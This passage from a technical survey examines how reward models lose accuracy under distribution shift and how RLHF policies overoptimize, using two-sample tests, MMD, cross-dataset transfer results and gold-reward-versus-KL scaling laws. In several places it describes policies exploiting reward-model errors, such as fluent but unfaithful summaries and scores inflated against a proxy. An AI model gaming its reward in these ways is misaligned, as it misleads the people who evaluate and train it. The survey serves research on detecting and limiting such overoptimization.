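$$p = 1-\Phi\big(2\sqrt{n}\,(a-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 responses gives p = 0.006.

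This formula treats all the responses as independent, but two responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, which makes the p-value somewhat too large. A permutation test avoids this problem by swapping the two marks at random within each prompt, recomputing the accuracy, and repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose accuracy equals or exceeds the real accuracy. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) also uses permutations for its baseline tests. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) describes another variant, which compares the classifier's average output on the two samples, so that confident predictions count more than marginal ones.

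Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier finds subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer responses for the test. The developer can sample as many responses from the policy as they want, but the supply of labeled ones is fixed.

### Significant differences that don't matter

Suppose the policy opens 4% of its answers with "Great question" and otherwise writes exactly like the labeled responses, which never contain the phrase. Total variation is 0.04, so the best possible classifier is right 52% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for how often the test detects a difference of a given size:

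| Held-out responses | p-value at 52% accuracy | Chance of detection at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 99% |

The proxy A-distance is 0.08 in every row. Only the sample size changes, and with 10,000 responses the test almost always detects a phrase that may not affect the reward model at all. The test can also miss a difference that matters. If the unusual 4% were answers that the reward model overrates by 10 points, the overestimation gap would be 0.4, but the test would give the same results. Developers should therefore report the classifier's accuracy along with the p-value, though even the accuracy doesn't show whether the difference matters.

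A classifier can use length or formatting alone to tell labeled responses from the policy's with high accuracy. If log response length is normally distributed and the policy's mean is one standard deviation higher, a classifier that only counts words is right 69% of the time, rising to 84% at two standard deviations. If 20% of labeled responses and 80% of the policy's contain a bulleted list, a classifier that only checks for lists is right 80% of the time.

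A sensible control is to train a second classifier that sees only length and formatting. If it reaches 80% accuracy and the full classifier reaches 82%, there is little evidence that anything else changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest looking at the examples the classifier gets right most confidently, which often reveals what it has learned to detect. But removing length from the comparison would be a mistake, because a test that matched responses by length could miss a failure like the one in the padded-answer example.

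### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures distance without a trained classifier. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that gives the similarity of two examples, and it compares the similarity within each distribution with the similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the labeled distribution and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the policy distribution. If the distributions are the same, the three averages cancel.

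The MMD depends heavily on the kernel. Suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean shifts by 1. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2s^2}$, where the width $s$ sets how close two values must be to count as similar, the squared MMD is 0.03 for $s$ = 0.1, 0.18 for $s$ = 1 and 0.01 for $s$ = 10. Because the same shift produces all three values, a squared MMD of 0.03 means little by itself, and a classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret.

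In experiments by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a small neural classifier and the standard MMD test were about equally good at detecting differences. With 216 test examples, the classifier always distinguished conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. The standard MMD test did so 91% of the time, and a faster approximation of it 26% of the time. For photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the classifier succeeded 99.7% of the time and the standard MMD test always did. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* notes that the classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD whose kernel comes from the classifier's predicted labels.

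### Distance and lost accuracy in older text tasks

Before reward models became common, language researchers tested whether the distance between datasets predicts lost accuracy. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 distance measures on 130 cases in which DistilBERT, a small language model, was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether reviews were positive. The table gives the correlation between distance and the drop in performance for some of the measures.

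| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, and Rényi divergence generalizes KL. Kashyap and colleagues computed both from the frequencies of the 10,000 most common words. These word-frequency measures did better on reviews than any measure based on DistilBERT's features, perhaps because the words themselves carry most of the sentiment. Changing the kernel roughly doubled or halved MMD's correlation with lost accuracy on two of the tasks.

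If these are ordinary linear correlations, the best measure explains about 23% of the variation in the drop in accuracy for parts of speech, 25% for names and 51% for reviews. That is useful for choosing which of several datasets to annotate first, but it would be an unreliable warning for a single case. Kashyap and colleagues also found that, by most measures, many texts were closer to another dataset than to their own, so the datasets weren't clearly separate.

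According to Kashyap and colleagues, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) had also found measures of this kind effective at predicting the drop in accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis. Michel's *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites both studies as evidence that the proxy A-distance is competitive for this purpose.

Later results were much less encouraging. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, studied more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models and seven tasks. They distinguish two kinds of drop. The source drop is a model's score on its own dataset minus its score on the new one. The target drop is the score of a model trained on the new dataset minus the original model's score on that dataset. If a model scores 90 on its own dataset and 75 on a new one, the source drop is 15. If a model trained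 on the new dataset would score 80, the target drop is 5, and the other 10 points are lost because the new dataset is harder.

The paper's correlations with Jensen-Shannon divergence vary widely by task. The last column of its table is for large language models given only a few examples in their prompt.

| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | Correlation with source drop, fine-tuned | Correlation with target drop, fine-tuned | Correlation with target drop, prompted |
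|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment toward specific aspects | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Answering questions | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Writing questions | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Summarization | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Writing titles | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

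Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, found no relation between the proxy A-distance and accuracy on new data. For 12 pairs of product types, they trained the language model BERT in four ways to classify Amazon reviews of one type, tested it on the other, and measured the distance between its features for the two. Plain training averaged 89.9% accuracy. Training that made the features hard to tell apart lowered the distance but gave the worst average accuracy, 87.7%. Continued pretraining on reviews of the new type lowered the distance about as much and reached 90.8%. Their own method reached 91.7%, though it left the distance almost as large as plain training did.

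### Why these studies disagree

Kashyap and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed the datasets. Karouzos and colleagues instead changed the training method and averaged over the same 12 pairs each time, so their distances differ only because the features differ. Their four averages show that a developer shouldn't compare two reward models by the distances in their respective features. One reason, from the theory, is that features can hide a change that matters. The averages can't show whether a more distant product type is harder for a given model.

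The difficulty of the new data explains much of the variation in the study by Calderon and colleagues. For five of the seven tasks, the difference in difficulty between the two datasets correlated at 0.86 or more with the source drop of fine-tuned models. A distance between texts does not directly measure difficulty, so it predicted the target drop at least as well as the source drop in every fine-tuned task. A distance also has little to predict when the losses are small, such as an average of only 0.2 points.

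The same distinction applies to reward models. If an optimized policy writes pairs of nearly equal quality, accuracy falls even without any mismatch between the old data and the new. To forecast accuracy itself, a developer has to know how hard the new comparisons are, which requires new labels. A distance has a better chance of predicting the target drop, which shows how much retraining would help.

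The weak correlations for prompted models may also matter for language-model judges that score answers from written instructions. These judges have no comparisons to measure distance from, except perhaps the few examples in their prompts. Reward models trained on many comparisons should behave more like the fine-tuned models, but none of these studies included one.

### Reward models on other people's comparisons

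*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on preference datasets other than the one they were trained on. Anthropic Helpful contains people's choices between two assistant replies, HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by GPT-4. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the datasets' original labels.

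| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18 points on Anthropic Helpful, while the model trained on Anthropic Helpful loses only 5 on HelpSteer3. The proxy A-distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence and MMD are all symmetric, so each gives a single value for this pair and can't predict both losses. The target drops are almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.6 points. Le and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3 8B, where the losses are 21 and 6 points and the target drops are 12.9 and 13.9. This fits the finding of Calderon and colleagues, but the other pairs of datasets fit it less well. Between HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, for example, the Llama models' target drops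 are 3.8 and 8.1 points.

Accuracy can even rise on unfamiliar data. A Llama reward model trained on Anthropic Harmless, a dataset about avoiding harmful replies, correctly ranked 72.5% of the held-out pairs from that dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer and less safe answers, it correctly ranked 92.6%, more than the 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. A distance-based alarm would have flagged this shift, even though accuracy rose by 20 points.

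Le and colleagues list average response lengths, which give a crude distance between datasets, though they didn't calculate a distance themselves. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3. A classifier could probably separate Anthropic Helpful from the other two by length alone. The pair with the largest length gap, Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, also has the largest average target drop for both Llama and Qwen. Of the other two pairs, the one with the larger gap has the larger drop for Llama but the smaller drop for Qwen. With only three pairs, even a perfect match would be weak evidence.

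Most of the study concerns weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from comparisons labeled by a small one. With the standard method, the large models scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset's own labels. The change of dataset accounted for 5.2 of these points, and the weak labels for the rest. Le and colleagues improved transfer by penalizing changes to the large model's internal features during training. The most accurate model was not the one whose features had changed least, which is another reason to be careful with distances measured inside a network.

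They also warn that the prompts, the responses and the labeling rules all change together between these datasets. Part of the lost accuracy may come from people and GPT-4 applying different standards, which no distance between texts can measure. Michel gives a similar example from translation, where professionals following slightly different conventions produce different "correct" translations of the same sentence. The training sets also differ in size, from 17,708 comparisons in HelpSteer3 to 115,396 in Anthropic Helpful. These results show how much accuracy a reward model can lose on another dataset, but not how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar text.

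### Equal distances, unequal losses

Two reward models can lose very different amounts of accuracy on the same new data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimization produces. The implicit reward for a response is proportional to the log ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on three preference datasets, starting from three language models, and tested each on five other datasets.

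On held-out data from their own training datasets, ordinary and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. For example, an ordinary and an implicit version of Gemma 2B, trained on the same Anthropic preference pairs, both ranked 70.8% of held-out pairs correctly. On the other datasets, the ordinary model's average accuracy fell 6.7 points to 64.1%, while the implicit model's fell 11.1 points to 59.7%.

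The two models have the same accuracy on labeled data, and any distance computed from the text alone is also the same for both. A forecast based only on these two quantities would therefore have been wrong by several points for at least one model. A critic trained on each model's own features might distinguish them.

The results for individual datasets also show that target drops are not always symmetric. Between the Anthropic comparisons and UltraFeedback, the ordinary Gemma 2B models had similar target drops of 12.4 and 13.8 points. But on UltraFeedback, the model trained on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, trailed the model trained on UltraFeedback by 11.5 points, while on Arena the UltraFeedback model was slightly better than Arena's own. A symmetric distance could not have predicted this difference either.

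### New prompts or new responses

During reinforcement learning, the prompts usually stay the same and the responses change, so it helps to know whether a shift in prompts or in responses reduces accuracy more. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on human comparisons of summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

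| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. A classifier can easily detect either change, so a test that reported perfect separation between original and translated text in both cases would miss this difference in lost accuracy. Calibration error, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose only when the responses were translated.

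LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to create shifts of any size. Accuracy fell as they altered more words, again mainly when the changes were in the responses. After light changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. After heavy changes, its confidence fell as well and its calibration was excellent. If a policy's drift has a similar effect, the reward model could be most overconfident early in the drift, when a warning would be most useful. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random edits resemble any real shift, and they concede that the original human preference may no longer hold for heavily damaged text.

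Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than expected. Without the original post, there is no way to tell whether a summary is faithful, so the reward model was probably scoring the summaries largely on how they were written. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A policy could exploit such a model by producing well-written summaries of things the post never mentioned.

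They also proposed a detector that needs only the reward model's scores for two responses, $r_1$ and $r_2$. It computes $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$ and treats pairs with high values as unfamiliar. A translated response pair got a higher value than an English one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This detector would be a bad choice for an optimized policy because higher scores make responses look more familiar. Two responses with scores of 0 get a value of −0.7, while two with scores of 3 get −3.7. Training raises the scores, so the policy's outputs would look more and more familiar as it learned to exploit the reward model.

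### Data that the reward model did not select

In all these tests, the reward model did not influence which responses it was tested on. In an earlier example, the 1% of responses with the highest scores were worthless, and best-of-200 sampling usually picked one of them. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so a static test on the same responses would measure about 98% accuracy.

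Le and colleagues ran a small experiment that involves some selection, in which reward models chose the best of four existing UltraFeedback responses. With standard weak-to-strong training, the model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 69.6% of pairs correctly and chose the best response 45.2% of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly and chose the best response 53.6% of the time. The gap was 6.8 points on pairs and 8.4 points on sets of four, but the two aren't directly comparable because guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. Choosing among four responses is also much milder selection than reinforcement learning.

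Lin and colleagues came closer to RLHF in another respect, by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts but replacing its responses with those of a Llama 3 model, both before and after preference training. However, the reward models they tested were based on Gemma and had not been used to train the Llama model. The new responses could therefore reflect the Llama model's tendencies, but could not include answers it had learned because these reward models scored them too highly.

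For this reason, a curve of accuracy against distance, measured on static data, probably underestimates the damage when optimization moves a policy the same distance. As in the example with normal distributions, the gap depends on the direction of the shift. Optimization favors directions that raise the reward model's score, while translators and dataset builders choose a direction without regard to the model's errors.

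Static tests can also overstate how much accuracy a reward model will lose during policy training. A policy in training usually answers familiar prompts, and its developer can keep the annotators' guidelines fixed. When the HelpSteer3 model lost 18 points on Anthropic Helpful, the prompts, writers and labeling rules were all new. The two biases work in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so a developer can't use a threshold from these studies, such as a proxy A-distance of 1, to decide when to stop training.

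## Experiments: gold reward plotted against KL divergence

Researchers can optimize policies by different amounts and plot each one's gold reward against its distance from the reference policy. The plot shows how far a policy can move before its gold reward falls, which static tests can't show. Researchers nearly always use KL divergence as the distance, because training already produces the probabilities needed to compute it. No published study seems to plot gold reward against H-divergence or the accuracy of a two-sample classifier, so KL divergence is the only distance with direct evidence of this kind.

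### Curves checked by people and by a second reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by the original posters. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. As optimization increased, their approval fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the policies with the highest predicted approval were the ones labelers liked least. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 wrote long, poor summaries that still gave the gist of the post.

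Pairwise accuracy fell even for a policy that labelers liked, taken from the main runs. On pairs of summaries from the supervised model, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained by reinforcement learning, the reward model agreed with labelers 62.3% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 60.4% of the time. The reward model's accuracy fell by about 7 points, but people also found these pairs harder to judge. Labeler agreement on the policy's pairs has a standard error of about 6 points, so the comparison is rough.

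Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also tried a check that doesn't require new human comparisons at every checkpoint. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used for training gave clearly higher scores. The other model had no influence on the policy, so the policy had probably begun to exploit errors specific to the model it was trained against. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may share some errors. This check can't detect those, so exploitation may start before the scores separate.

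They also found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence for much of training. Their explanation is that doubling a small change in the policy's probabilities doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence. Later studies therefore measured distance by the square root of KL divergence.

Crowdworkers then compared snapshots of another policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the gap came from the prompts. In training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the test it took part in the whole conversation. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results. A KL divergence measured on the training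 prompts does not capture this change in prompts.

An average KL divergence can also hide differences between kinds of prompts. For one earlier policy, no single KL budget would have been right for both harmlessness and helpfulness. The policy had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any distress. Its harmlessness scores were already at the upper end of those in the labeled data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that it was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness.

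### A larger model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more gold scores than people could supply, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and, separately, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They used no KL penalty except in one experiment.

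They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled gold reward to a standard deviation of 1. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own α and β. In both formulas, α sets the initial rise and β sets how quickly the gains run out. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small $d$.

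Gao et al. chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, although the test used the same reward models and the same method. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They could therefore predict the gold reward better than they could predict how far the proxy would overestimate it, which also depends on the proxy score.

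For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, but larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold reward began to fall at a larger KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no regular trend.

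Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to ordinary noise in the reward model, which wastes some of the optimization but never makes gold reward fall, as in the earlier example with normal distributions. They expect β to come mostly from outputs unlike the training data, where the rules the reward model learned stop working. If they are right, β describes the failure that distance should predict. But they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it, for example by adding labels for the unfamiliar outputs.

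The gold model also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy selected "A sponge" at n = 10, which has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts, and they measure agreement with a larger model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors that people would notice.

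### Where the curves peak

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Squaring this $d$ gives the KL divergence at the peak, and substituting $d$ into the corresponding reward formula gives the peak gold reward.

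| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta^2$ | $e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the value of $d$ at the maximum.)

Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in plots, so the following values are illustrative. Suppose best-of-n has α = 0.6 and β = 0.12. Gold reward then peaks at 0.75 when $d=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400. A discriminator's accuracy has almost stopped rising by then, so it would predict the peak poorly.

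Suppose reinforcement learning has α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The peak has almost the same height, 0.74, but is at 55 nats. Its location is also very sensitive to β. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats, and raising β by 10% moves it to 32 nats. The same changes move the best-of-n peak only to 7.7 and 5.2 nats.

A developer doesn't have to stop training exactly at the peak. Each formula has the same shape relative to its own peak, whatever its coefficients. The table gives the share of the maximum gain that a policy keeps if training stops too early or too late.

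| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A KL budget within a factor of two of the right value would therefore keep most of the gain, and a budget that is too small loses less than one that is too large by the same factor. This is the best argument for using a fixed budget, but it applies only where the formulas do. If gold reward collapsed suddenly, as in the earlier example with rare large errors, a misjudged budget could lose much more.

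A developer could also collect gold scores early in a run, fit the formula and extrapolate to the peak, which needs new labels but not at every checkpoint. In the best-of-n example, the true gold reward is 0.48 at 1 nat and 0.61 at 2 nats. If the measurement at 2 nats is 0.03 too high, the predicted peak moves from 6.25 to 15.9 nats, and stopping there would keep 65% of the gain at the true peak. A measurement 0.03 too low puts the predicted peak at 3.6 nats. Even an average of 1,100 independent gold scores has a standard error of about 0.03. Gao and colleagues could extrapolate more reliably because their gold model could score as many responses as they wanted.

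### How well KL divergence predicts the peak

For a given reward model and optimization method, KL divergence predicted well when gold reward would peak. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy started from a higher score and gained less. The larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps. Stopping it at the step where the smaller policy peaked would therefore have been too early, while stopping it at the same KL divergence would have been about right. This is a small test, however, because it covers only two policy sizes.

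The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks for one optimization method can't be assumed to hold for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same difference with human labelers, who judged best-of-n and PPO policies about equally good when their average proxy reward was the same, even though the PPO policies were farther from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

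Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths and found, surprisingly, that the penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, much like stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the overestimation gap. So even for one reward model and one algorithm, KL divergence did not determine the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect could be sensitive to the training settings.

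This need not contradict the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues in which a KL penalty kept gold reward from collapsing. A penalty can prevent a collapse by keeping the policy from moving too far from the reference policy. If that is its only effect, a developer could do as well without it by saving checkpoints and picking the one with the highest gold reward.

The coefficients also have to be refitted for each reward model. In the reinforcement learning example, a 10% fall in β nearly doubles the best KL divergence, and β falls as reward models get larger. A KL budget that suits a small reward model would therefore stop a policy too early with a large one, and a budget that suits a large reward model would cause overoptimization with a small one. Reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to yield similar gold rewards at n = 1,000, whether that loss was due to their size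 or their data. This evidence is weak, but if the pattern holds more widely, held-out loss could help transfer a budget between reward models, at least when the labels come from the same source.

### Direct alignment methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimization leads to overoptimization even though it involves no reward scores on unfamiliar text for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using direct preference optimization and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

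Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model moved farthest from the reference policy under the same constraints and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well. The data therefore don't show which formula is right, but the choice matters for extrapolation. The best-of-n formula predicts that all the gain is lost at 4 times the peak's KL divergence, while the reinforcement learning formula predicts this at 7.4 times.

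A policy can drift toward unfamiliar responses even without a reward model to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimizes the loss. A policy that always writes C, which no annotator has seen, therefore fits the data as well as one that splits its outputs evenly between A and B. In a slightly larger artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

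Gold reward can thus rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, even when no separate reward model scores new text, so the cause can't be identified from the curve alone. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons didn't help either, because it had no clear relation to win rate among models of the same size.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

None of these studies gives a rule for setting a KL budget from the amount of labeled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer has $M$ comparisons, made without knowing which prompt will come up, and a KL budget of $K$ nats. However the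 developer uses the comparisons, the gain in average gold reward over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part about $K$ is the earlier bound for normally distributed errors, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, applied to gold reward instead.

The part about $M$ comes from counting responses. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and contain no information about the rest. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a developer who knew the exact rewards of those responses could only pick the best one, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is typically at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Because of the logarithm, this limit rises very slowly with more data. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons (500 times the data) raises it by 37%, from 3.8σ to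 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which produces a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about $e^K$ suitable responses from this set, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked. As the quantities grow, the gain approaches at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

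The same result holds for noisy comparisons if the developer ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. For very large $M$, the two bounds differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$, because $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. This is good advice about how a budget should scale, but it doesn't give a number. With 300,000 comparisons, the lower and upper bounds level off at 6.7 and 13.3 nats if $p=1$, and at 2.0 and 8.7 nats if $p=0.01$. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized quantity, and nobody can measure it for a real dataset.

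The theorem doesn't predict overoptimization either. In the proof, the proxy reward of each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward and average gold reward are then equal for every policy, so there is no overestimation gap, and a larger budget can never lower gold reward. The gain levels off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. Gold reward can fall only if the reward model is worse than this ideal one, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much worse real reward models are.

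### Testing the theorem with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the responses to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. To test each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n selection achieved at any n.

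They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses by proxy reward, as in the example with padded answers. In some runs they also added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

In each setting, they modeled the peak gold reward of ten proxies as a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$. The table gives the share of variance that three of these functions explain in seven of the ten settings.

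| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
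| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Slow, roughly logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$. The results are much weaker evidence on whether the right function is $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant in any of the smallest proxy's four settings. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions are hard to distinguish over this range because, when scaled and shifted to match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

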